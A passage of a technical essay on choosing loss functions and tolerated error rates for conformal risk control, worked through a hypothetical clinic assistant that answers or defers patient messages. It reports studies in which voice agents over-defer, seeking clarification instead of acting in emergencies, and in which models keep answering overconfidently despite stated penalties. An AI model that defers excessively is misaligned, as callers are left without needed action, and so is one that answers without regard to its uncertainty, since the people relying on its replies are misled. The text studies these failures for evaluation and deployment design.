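*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (He, Adam and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that counts only missed failures in radiotherapy checks. Before treating a patient, physicists measure whether the machine delivers the planned dose. The model predicts the result so that they can skip the measurement for plans that look safe. The loss is 1 if the model clears a plan that would fail and 0 otherwise, so needless measurements don't add to it. In one test on plans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, standard conformal risk control and a new variant both caught every failing plan, so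 both had a loss of zero, even though the standard method saved 27% of the measurements and the new one saved 75%.

He and colleagues want to limit the share of failing plans that are cleared without being measured, but their formula averages the loss over all plans. Only 19 of their 988 plans failed, so a rule that cleared every plan without measuring any would miss all 19 and still meet a 5% limit, with a risk of 1.9%. To limit the share of failing plans it misses, the hospital has to average the loss over the failing plans alone.

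### Partial credit

Many question-answering benchmarks give partial credit for words that an answer shares with a reference answer. The usual measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The loss is 1 minus this score.

Suppose the reference answer is "take one 5 mg tablet twice a day" and the assistant writes "take one 50 mg tablet twice a day". Ignoring the article "a", six of the seven words match, so the loss is only 0.14 for a tenfold overdose. If the assistant instead writes "5 mg in the morning and again at night", which is correct, only two words match and the loss is 0.73. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this loss on a set of general-knowledge questions and chose α = 0.3 because answers at that level were typically nearly correct. They acknowledge that correct answers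 can lose marks for not matching the reference, and treat this as part of the randomness of the task. This loss is reasonable for trivia, but a clinic could not use it for doses.

Requiring an exact match keeps an overdose from counting as a minor error, but it can make the system useless. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested three losses on a program that draws boxes around railway signals in pictures taken from a train. Calibration enlarges the boxes until the risk is at most α, which was 0.1 for all three losses. The strictest loss counted a picture as an error unless the boxes completely covered at least 75% of its signals. The second was the share of signals not completely covered, and the third was the share of the signals' area left uncovered. With the same detector, the boxes grew by average factors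 of 9.83, 3.22 and 1.56 respectively. Andéol and colleagues call the first set of boxes unusable in practice. They took the 75% threshold from an earlier study, which they say chose it arbitrarily.

### Severity weights

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) gives a full table of weights for a test of voice agents in which the right action depends on how a caller sounds or what is audible in the background. A situation that threatens life has a weight of 10, financial loss or fraud 5, a duty to a vulnerable customer 4, privacy 2 and poor service 1. Mangla multiplies this weight by a second one for what the agent did: 1.0 for carrying out an unsafe request, 0.5 for failing to act, 0.2 for overreacting or making a service error, and 0.1 for asking a question or passing the call to a person. Fifty service errors in situations with a weight of 1 therefore count as much as one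 unsafe action when a life is at stake.

The advantage of publishing these numbers is that anyone can dispute them. Mangla himself questions the weight of only 0.1 for deferring a call when somebody's life is in danger. When he replaced the weights 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking of the systems did not change, but changing the weight on deferral reordered the middle of it. The severity weights still matter to a clinic, because α is a fixed threshold and a stable ranking does not show which systems meet it. Mangla found that the number of agents with lower risk than a simple system that reads only a transcript depended on the weights.

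Mangla writes that judging agents by risk alone rewards paralysis. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni was among the three agents with the lowest risk, yet it asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that required protective action and took exactly the right action on only 9% of calls.

### Needless referrals

The clinic could discourage excessive deferral by assigning a loss of 0.02 to every message that goes to the nurse. This would break the condition that a stricter threshold never raises the loss, because deferring a message the system would have answered correctly would raise the loss from 0 to 0.02. To fix this, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose counting, for each case, the largest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one.

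In the clinic, the repair leads to more deferrals, which the charge was meant to discourage. Any right reply would be deferred at some stricter threshold, so each right reply now counts as 0.02 as well. The 999 calibration messages therefore have a loss of at least 0.02 each, or about 20 in total. The limit allows a total of 49, which leaves room for only 29 wrong replies in calibration instead of 49. The clinic has to raise the threshold and send more messages to the nurse.

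Learn-then-test doesn't need the repair, but an assistant that defers everything would have a risk of 0.02 and still pass. A separate limit on deferral is more direct. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial with simulated scores, sets one for a language model that checks whether a source supports an answer. At least 80% of the model's "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of its "not hallucinated" verdicts must be right, and it may abstain on at most 20% of cases. With the calibrated thresholds, the model met all three targets and abstained on 7.7% of the test cases. If the clinic's limits conflict, no threshold will meet them all, and the clinic will have to hire another nurse, find a better assistant or accept more errors.

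### Who decides that a reply is wrong

At λ = 0.70, clinicians marked 49 of the assistant's calibration replies as wrong. If they missed a third of the wrong replies, the true number is about 73, and the joint error rate is about 7.3%, not the 4.9% the clinic believes it to be.

Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous. *SCOPE* (2026), on language models that pick the better of two answers, reversed up to 20% of the calibration labels at random. When most answers are right, random reversals mark more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right, so calibration produced stricter thresholds and the true error rate stayed under the 10% limit. The stricter thresholds also lowered the answer rate, which fell almost to zero in many configurations with 20% of the labels reversed.

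Lenient labels have the opposite effect. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual check marks a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, but queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. Liu and colleagues used these labels to calibrate thresholds with a risk limit of 10%. Two experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing the automatic labels. Based on the experts' labels, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other.

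A stricter automatic check, which compares the queries on several databases, was not much closer to the experts' judgments. Only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong according to the experts, as were 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Part of the problem was the answer key, in which the study estimated that 17.5% of the reference queries were defective.

Labellers also need to look for harmful omissions. Every sentence in a reply that calls a rash probably harmless may be true, yet the reply may fail to mention that the patient should come in if a fever develops. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians judged possible medical actions as beneficial or harmful, and the benchmark included a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), omissions made up more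 than 80% of the severe errors in that benchmark. In *IatroBench* (2026), which scored the two kinds of harm separately, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful content and 1.13 for harmful omissions. A clinic that looked only for harmful statements would therefore think the model was nearly harmless.

The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* made 12,747 annotations, which few clinics could afford. *No-Harm-Jury* therefore proposes that several language models grade the harm together. A model can read more replies than a clinician can, but it applies its own standard of what counts as an error. The main scores in *IatroBench* came from Anthropic's Opus, which also had the lowest omission score of the six models tested. That score may be deserved, but Liu and colleagues found that confidence scores built with one automatic check looked better in all 16 comparisons when the same check supplied the labels.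 A clinic should not let the model that writes its replies be their only grader, and it should have clinicians grade a sample of the same replies.

### Separate limits for separate errors

An operator who can't decide how much worse one error is than another can set a separate limit for each. The method from Angelopoulos and colleagues is to calibrate a threshold for each type of error and deploy the strictest. The clinic might allow 5% wrong replies of any kind and 0.1% dangerous ones. With 999 calibration messages, the second limit allows no dangerous replies in calibration, because even with none the method's estimate of the rate is (0 + 1) / 1,000, or 0.1%. If the clinic lowers that limit to 0.05%, no threshold qualifies and every message goes to the nurse.

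*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. For example, a patient might ask which of two new tablets caused a rash when the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model's confidence in its answer helps tell right answers from wrong ones, but barely distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Wagner therefore adds a second score, read from the model's internal activations, which estimates whether the question can be answered. The system answers only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

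The limit for unanswerable questions is 0.15 and the limit for wrong answers is 0.50, with δ = 0.10. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the system met both limits and released 75% of the model's correct answers. A single confidence threshold also met both limits but released 31%. The test included only 16 correct answers, so the system released 12 and the threshold released 5. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, it met both limits in 68 of them.

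The 0.50 limit is the share of the model's wrong answers that the system may release. It does not directly limit the share of released answers that are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gets 42 of every 100 answerable questions right and 58 wrong. Under the limit, the system may release 29 of the wrong answers alongside about 32 right ones, so nearly half of the released answers could be wrong. In calibration, the system released only 3 of 18 wrong answers. With two thresholds, no model met a wrong-answer limit below 0.50, partly because the calibration sets contained so few wrong answers.

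### Weighting an agent's actions by their consequences

The loss matters even more when a system acts instead of answering. An agent that repeats a search by mistake wastes a second, while one that sends money to the wrong account may never get it back. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss from a failed action as the action's consequence, scored from 0 to 1. The operator assigns each tool a severity based on factors such as whether it can change data or move money, and the system adjusts that severity for the size of the action.

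Before each action, CASEL multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated consequence. It then chooses whether to execute the action directly, verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the environment or ask a person to approve it, whichever has the lowest combined cost of expected harm, computing and interruption. What it may choose depends on whether the action can be undone. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three simpler rules in a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each, at equal computing cost:

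| Basis for choosing which actions to check | Tasks with a severe failure | Mean harm per task | Tasks with no failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |

The best rule for choosing which actions to check depends on how failures are counted. If every failure counts equally, it is best to check the actions most likely to fail. If only severe failures count, it is best to check the most consequential actions. If harm adds up, it is best to rank actions by their likelihood of failure multiplied by the severity of the consequences. CASEL comes close to the lowest mean harm with about 30% fewer requests for approval. These results rest on assumed figures for how well each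 kind of check works, and Zhang and colleagues do not present them as evidence about real deployments.

The simulation also shows that a familiar α can mislead when applied to a new scale. With no checks, the agent caused a severe failure in 33% of tasks. Its mean harm was 0.428 per task but only 0.021 per action, so an operator who applied α = 0.05 to each action would let it run unchecked. When Zhang and colleagues halved the severity estimates, severe failures under CASEL rose from 7.02% to 18.8% of tasks.

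### Whether the loss is a technical matter

The choice of loss is more than a technical detail, because the guarantee is valid for any loss that meets the method's conditions and so cannot help anyone decide which of these losses to use. For example, a loss of 0 for every output meets all the conditions. The guarantee then holds at any α but gives patients no protection.

Engineers can inform the choice because they know which losses the method can handle and how many labelled cases each one needs. They can also rescale the loss and α together without affecting anyone. But no theorem determines how many parking mistakes are as bad as one wrong dose.

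Many professions have already defined what counts as an error, so engineers can adopt an existing standard, which is much better than making one up. For example, the model from He and colleagues counts a radiotherapy plan as failing if fewer than 95% of the measured points match the planned dose within set tolerances, a threshold that comes from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. However, the association recommends a distance tolerance of 2 millimetres, and He and colleagues used 3, which many hospitals still accept. Some of the plans they counted as safe might have failed under the recommended tolerance.

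## Deriving the rate from the costs of error and deferral

Once the clinic has decided what counts as a wrong reply, it can try to calculate how many to accept. Suppose a wrong reply costs £200 on average, including the harm to the patient and the work of putting it right, and passing a message to the nurse costs £20, including the nurse's time and the patient's wait. These amounts are invented, and a real clinic would have to get them from the people who bear the errors and the delays. The cost ratio is the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of a wrong reply, here 0.1.

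### Chow's rule

If a draft has a 4% chance of being wrong, sending it costs 0.04 × £200, or £8, on average. A deferral costs £20, so the assistant should send the draft. A draft with a 15% chance of being wrong costs £30 on average, so that message should go to the nurse. The two options cost the same when the chance of error is 10%, which is the cost ratio. In general, the system should answer a case if

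probability of error × cost of an error ≤ cost of deferring

or, dividing both sides by the cost of an error,

probability of error ≤ cost ratio

Chow's rule chooses whichever option, answering or deferring, has the lower expected cost in each case. Because the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, no other rule can have a lower average cost. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the system should never defer when the cost of deferral is more than half the cost of an error.

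*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) dates the rule to a paper Chow published in 1957. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. If an operator raises the limit on a single case's chance of error from 10% to 11%, each newly answered case has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so about one in ten of them will be. The operator can add up such steps to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each limit, without any labels.

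All of this assumes the error probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Language models' probabilities can be very wrong. On the eight datasets in Kotte's experiments, the models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their average loss ranged from 3% to 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, average confidence was 81%, but the models got 80% of the answers wrong. A clinic therefore has to check its confidence scores against labelled messages before it treats the scores as probabilities.

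### Including the nurse's errors

The £20 does not cover the nurse's mistakes. If the nurse gets 3% of messages wrong and these errors also cost £200 each, a deferral costs another £6 on average, and the cost ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Chow's rule then becomes

assistant's probability of error ≤ nurse's probability of error + (cost of time and waiting ÷ cost of an error)

where both probabilities are for the message in question. If the nurse gets 15% of questions about rare drug interactions wrong, the limit for those questions is 25%. The assistant should answer one even if its draft has a 20% chance of being wrong, because the nurse is only slightly more accurate and costs £20 more. Madras and colleagues built the same comparison into training.

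The rule also has to account for a growing queue. In the earlier example of a stricter limit, the nurse's errors rose from 60 on 2,000 messages to 720 on 6,000, an increase of 16.5 errors per hundred extra messages. The clinic has to use this figure instead of the nurse's average of 12%, because each extra message also makes the nurse less accurate on the messages already in the queue. The stricter limit prevented only 15 of the assistant's errors per hundred extra messages, fewer than the nurse added.

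In the examples below, the cost ratio of 0.1 includes everything a deferral costs, with the nurse's errors counted.

### Why the cost ratio is not α

Chow's limit, the cost ratio, applies to each case separately, while α limits an average. If no answered case has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and most have less, the average is below 10%. Setting α equal to the cost ratio, as Kotte does for the selective error rate, therefore allows a higher error rate than Chow's limit does.

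Kotte's own formula for utility shows what goes wrong. With a wrong answer counted as 1, it gives the cost per case as

selective error rate × answer rate + cost ratio × (1 − answer rate)

If the selective error rate equals the cost ratio, the average cost per case, in units of the cost of one error, also equals the cost ratio, whatever the answer rate is. Deferring every case costs the same, so a system that runs at Kotte's optimal target is no better than having no system at all.

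Suppose the error probabilities of the assistant's drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the clinic sends every draft whose error probability is below some limit, the results are as follows:

| Highest error probability sent | Share answered | Selective error rate | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | – | 0.1000 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.0925 |
| 10% (Chow's rule) | 20% | 5% | 0.0900 |
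| 15% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.0925 |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.1000 |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 0.2500 |

Under Chow's rule, the assistant answers 20% of messages and gets 5% of those wrong. The cost is 0.2 × 0.05 for the errors plus 0.8 × 0.1 for the deferrals, or 0.09 in total. With α at 0.10, the assistant answers 40% of messages and the cost is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.10, the same as answering none. Sending the drafts with error probabilities between 10% and 20% adds as much cost as sending the safer drafts saves.

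The mistake is worse if α limits the joint error rate. A joint limit of 10% lets the assistant send drafts with up to a 32% chance of being wrong. It then answers 63% of messages at a cost of 0.137 per message, so the clinic would do better to switch it off.

The cost ratio is still useful as a ceiling on α. If the assistant's selective error rate is above the cost ratio, the clinic would do better to defer every message. The best α is below the ceiling, but how far below depends on how the error probabilities are distributed. In the example it was half the cost ratio because the probabilities were spread evenly. Suppose instead that 70% of drafts have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 30% have a 30% chance. Under Chow's rule, the assistant sends only the drafts with a 1% chance of error, so the best α is 1%. If the clinic kept α at 5%, the assistant would also answer more than a third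 of the harder messages, each at an expected cost three times that of a deferral.

A clinic without reliable probabilities can look for the cheapest threshold in its calibration data. The invented results from the learn-then-test example give these costs for 999 messages, again with a cost ratio of 0.1:

| Threshold λ | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers added at this step | Total cost, in wrong replies |
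|---|---|---|---|---|
| None answered | 0 | 0 | – | 99.9 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 82.9 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 3.5% | 69.9 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 16 | 6.0% | 65.9 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 8.0% | 63.9 |
| 0.70 | 760 | 49 | 15.6% | 72.9 |

Of these thresholds, 0.80 has the lowest total cost, with a selective error rate of 4.0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises that rate to only 6.4%, but 15.6% of the added answers are wrong. That exceeds the cost ratio of 10%, so each added answer costs more on average than a deferral. With a 5% limit, fixed-sequence testing stopped at 0.85. The guarantee adds a cost equal to two wrong replies in 999 messages, which seems acceptable.

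### What a chosen α implies about costs

An operator who sets α directly to avoid assigning a cost to errors is still weighing errors against deferrals. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) studied three ways to specify the operator's goal. The operator can state the cost of a deferral and minimise total cost, cap the selective error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the error rate. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to answer cases whose error probability is below some limit and defer those above it. Cases exactly at the limit may need to be answered or deferred at random so that the average meets the target.

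The reason is easiest to see when the error rate is capped at α. If a system answers a risky case while deferring a safer one, swapping them reduces its expected errors without changing the number of answers. The best system therefore answers cases in order of increasing risk until the average error probability of its answers reaches α. The last case it answers has an error probability of at least α, and that probability is the cost ratio that α implies. Franc and Prusa give an explicit relation between α and the cost ratio in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*.

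In the example with evenly spread probabilities, an α of 5% implies a cost ratio of 10%, and an α of 10% implies 20%. The implied ratio can also be calculated from data. In the clinic's conformal risk control example, the threshold was 0.70. Compared with a threshold of 0.80, this avoids 160 deferrals but adds 25 wrong replies, so it makes sense only if a wrong reply is at most 6.4 times as bad as a deferral. A medical director who believes that a wrong reply is ten times as bad has therefore set α too high.

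The three approaches require different information. To apply Chow's rule, the clinic needs the costs and an accurate error probability for each message, but it doesn't need to know what other messages will arrive. To cap the error rate, it doesn't need the costs, and its confidence score only has to rank messages correctly. But it needs labelled messages that resemble the future ones, because the average error rate depends on the whole mix. A fixed answer rate requires the least information. If the nurse can handle 3,000 of the 10,000 messages a month, the clinic passes on the 3,000 with the lowest confidence scores, and it can find that cut-off without any labels. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* recommends this approach when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the abstained cases. The drawback is that the error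 rate then depends on how many messages the nurse has time to handle.

The approaches also give different limits when the mix of messages changes. Suppose the clinic with evenly spread probabilities has set α at 5%, so it sends only drafts with at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The clinic then moves, and a fifth of all messages are now questions about the new address, which the assistant always gets right. These answers lower the average error rate, so the clinic can recalibrate to the same α and send drafts with up to a 17% chance of being wrong. Patients with difficult questions then get riskier replies because other patients asked easy ones. Under Chow's rule, the limit would have stayed at 10%. This is a good reason to base the limit on costs rather than a fixed α wherever the clinic can estimate both the costs and the probabilities.

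### When the costs are uncertain

Suppose the clinic knows only that the ratio of deferral cost to error cost is between 0.05 and 0.20. If error probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the assistant should answer the 10% of messages with an error probability below 0.05 and defer the 60% above 0.20. Only the decisions on the remaining 30% depend on the exact ratio.

For those messages, the clinic can cap its regret, which is the extra cost compared with what it would have chosen had it known the true ratio. If it sets the limit at 0.05 and the true ratio is 0.20, the regret is 0.0225 per message, equivalent to 225 wrong replies a month. If it sets the limit halfway, at 0.125, the regret is at most 0.0056 per message, or 56 wrong replies a month. In this example the regret grows with the square of the gap between the limit and the true ratio, because a larger gap affects more messages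 and costs more on each. A rough estimate of the cost ratio is therefore much better than none, and refining it gains little.

### When the worst outcome is very bad

Minimising the average cost may be a mistake if a few outcomes are disastrous. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who wants a guarantee about how well a decision will turn out. It uses value at risk, a measure from finance, which for a given α is the highest utility that a decision reaches with probability at least 1 − α.

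Suppose a patient writes about a sore calf, and the system returns a prediction set that contains the true cause with 95% probability. The set contains a muscle strain and a skin infection but not a blood clot. The assistant can send self-care advice or arrange for the nurse to call, with these invented losses:

| | Muscle strain | Skin infection | Blood clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care advice | 0 | 4 | 1,000 |
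| Nurse calls | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Kiyani and colleagues proved that a decision maker who has only the prediction set and wants the best value at risk should take the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. They call this the max-min rule. Within the set, the worst loss is 4 for self-care advice and 5 for the nurse's call, so the assistant sends the advice. They also proved that prediction sets designed for this purpose contain all the information such a decision maker needs.

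The last column shows the rule's weakness. The blood clot has no effect on the result, and would have none even if the loss were a million, because value at risk does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. Kiyani and colleagues mention conditional value at risk, which does depend on this, but leave it to later work.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, return to the average loss and ask how high it could be. The set's guarantee leaves up to 5% of the probability unaccounted for. In the worst case, all of that 5% falls on the worst outcome outside the set and the other 95% falls on the worst outcome inside it. The average loss is then

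worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

if the worst loss outside is the larger of the two, and otherwise just the worst loss inside. For self-care advice this gives 4 + 0.05 × 996, or 53.8. For the nurse's call it gives 5 + 0.05 × 5, or 5.25, so the nurse should call. In this example the advice becomes the better choice only if α is below about 0.1%. In Wang and Dobriban's experiments on medical diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, their method made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, with the largest gains where outcomes outside the set were very costly.

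One problem with the formula is that it assumes the worst outcome for the whole 5%. The true chance of a clot might be one in ten thousand, in which case the advice would have been fine. If any sore calf, headache or rash could conceivably be fatal, the rule will send nearly all patients with these symptoms to the nurse. The formula also assumes that the 95% guarantee holds for this particular patient. Wang and Dobriban apply the formula to sets with the usual guarantee, which holds only on average, and rely on experiments to show that it still helps.

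In both methods, the costs determine what to do once somebody has chosen α, but neither derives α from them. Kiyani and colleagues treat α as a user-defined threshold, and Wang and Dobriban take it as given.

### Choosing from a menu of error rates

Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, show the decision maker the estimated consequences of each choice in advance. They study plans that must work across a range of outcomes, such as a power company's schedule for a range of possible demand. A wider range is safer but makes the plan more expensive. Their method reverses conformal risk control by starting from the settings instead of a tolerated risk. For each setting, it estimates how often the outcome will fall outside the range and how large the regret will be, meaning the extra cost compared with a plan made in full knowledge of the outcome.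 These estimates form a curve, and the decision maker picks a point on it.

The estimate for each setting is (total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1), the same expression that conformal risk control compares with α. The clinic can use it to draw up a menu from its 999 calibration messages:

| Threshold λ | Messages that get a wrong reply | Messages that go to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1% | 60% |
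| 0.85 | 1.7% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 5.0% | 24% |

The medical director can use this menu without stating a cost ratio. Choosing between 0.80 and 0.70 means deciding whether to accept 250 more wrong replies to spare the nurse 1,600 messages a month, which is much easier to think about than what α should be.

The director chooses the threshold after seeing the calibration data, which can bias the estimated error rate. Suppose several thresholds have the same true error rate. By luck, one will look better than the others on the calibration messages, and the director will tend to choose it. Its estimated error rate is then probably too low. Because the calibration messages influenced the choice and the next message did not, they are no longer exchangeable with it.

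Zhou and Zhu solve this by splitting the calibration data at random. The decision maker sees only the curve from one half and chooses a setting. The method then estimates that setting's error rate and regret from the other half, which had no influence on the choice, so the guarantee holds again. Each half has fewer cases, which makes the estimates more cautious. The method also works only once, because a director who dislikes the second estimate and chooses again has let the second half influence the choice too, and needs new data.

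They tested the method on four standard planning problems, including stock ordering and investment portfolios. The settings it selected were close to the best one for a given preference. Three older approaches fixed the rate of missed outcomes at 5% in advance. These missed few outcomes but had high regret, which shows that fixing the rate at 5% without looking at the alternatives can lead to worse decisions. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the guarantee holds only on average, so a particular menu may still be somewhat too optimistic.

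### Giving each person a probability

Even a well-chosen α applies the same cost ratio to every patient. Suppose a draft has an 8% chance of being wrong. For a healthy patient who needs an answer before work, a wrong reply might be five times as bad as waiting for the nurse, so an error chance of up to 20% would be acceptable. For a frail patient on several medicines, it might be fifty times as bad, which lowers the limit to 2%. A single threshold would either send both patients the draft or refer both to the nurse, although only the healthy patient should get the draft.

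*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 8% occur 8% of the time. If a decision maker knows nothing beyond what the model knows and wants the lowest expected loss, the correct probabilities are all the information they need. They can apply their own costs even if these differ from the ones the developers had in mind. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, and there is no single best way for such a person to use it. In the paper's example, a doctor judging a photograph of a patient's skin might reasonably act on possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse. A set containing both diagnoses doesn't show whether the chance of melanoma is 1% or 40%.

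In partial reply, Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are the right information for someone who minimises average loss, but argue that prediction sets are right for someone who wants a guarantee. Hullman and colleagues agree that such caution may suit some medical decisions, but say it won't suit every use.

A more practical reply is that calibrated probabilities are hard to get. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Kotte's figures show how far language models' raw confidence can be from their actual accuracy, and a threshold set by conformal methods keeps its guarantee even when the scores are badly calibrated. This reply is weaker for the clinic than for a doctor choosing among hundreds of diagnoses, because the clinic needs only one probability for each draft, the chance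 that it is wrong. It can estimate that from a moderate number of labelled messages, at least on average over drafts with similar scores.

Hullman and colleagues also point out that the person may have information the model doesn't. A doctor who has examined the patient can make a worse decision by trusting a calibrated probability over their own observations, because the probability is correct only on average over patients with the same model inputs.

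The objection is most convincing when a professional sees the output and then decides. In the clinic, the assistant decides whether to send a reply before anyone sees the message, so somebody has to set a limit in advance. But the clinic could set a lower limit for frail patients, or let patients choose to have a nurse answer everything. Either would reflect differences in costs better than a single α.

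### Telling the model what an error costs

Developers can also try to build the cost ratio into the model's behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models instead reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who optimise for such tests will get models that guess.

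Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive when c is above t and negative when it is below. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than t confident. At a target of 50% a wrong answer loses one point, and at 90% it loses nine. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.

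This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. Compared with answering correctly, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. The ratio of the first loss to the second is therefore 1 − t, so a target of 90% corresponds to the clinic's ratio of 0.1. As with Chow's rule, the target applies to each answer separately, so a model that follows it perfectly will usually have an error rate well below 10%. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main existing tests to adopt penalties, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

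Stating the penalty helps only if models respond to it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by giving models questions with a stated penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, so with a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The questions came from a school mathematics set and two harder sets, including the very difficult academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

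The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then took the decision away from the models and applied the optimal rule to the confidence the models had stated. This improved the score of all ten models in their results for Humanity's Last Exam. The scores below are averages over penalties of 10 and above, adjusted for the size of the penalty:

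| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, and all ten models scored below that even with the optimal rule. The rule depends on accurate confidence, and the models were far too confident. Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the optimal rule more often than any other model, on 62% of questions, but this is little evidence of good judgment, because its stated confidence was often so high that the rule favored answering.

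The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models that have replaced them. Developers could also train models to respond to penalties, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest. An operator can easily test a particular model by raising the stated penalty and counting how often it abstains. If the count barely changes, the operator has to apply the cost ratio outside the model, with a threshold calibrated on labelled cases.

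## Acceptable risk in law and regulation

Regulators limit risk, but rarely as an average loss per case, as α does. A clinic that cannot put a number on how bad a wrong reply would be can therefore rarely take α from the law. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, regulators combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and ask whether the benefits justify accepting that combination.

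*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes risk limits for the most capable AI models and collects precedents from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, many industries require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

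These limits apply per hour or per year, while α applies per case. To convert one into the other, suppose that a patient sends the clinic 12 messages a year, that 5% of all messages get a wrong reply, and that one wrong reply in 100,000 leads to a death. All three numbers are invented. The patient's yearly risk of death from the assistant is then

12 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.000006

or six in a million. By the nuclear regulator's standards, this is tolerable only if the clinic cannot reasonably reduce it. To bring it down to one in a million, the clinic would have to lower α to about 0.8%. For a patient who writes once a year, an α of 5% would already be strict enough.

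So the clinic cannot derive α from a legal risk limit unless it also knows how often people use the assistant and how often a wrong reply does serious harm. The second figure is much harder to get. α also stays the same however many people use the system. With α at 5%, one clinic sends up to 6,000 wrong replies a year, and a vendor that supplies a thousand such clinics sends up to six million. At the invented death rate, the clinic's wrong replies would cause about one death every 17 years, and the vendor's about 60 a year.

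### How regulators have chosen the level

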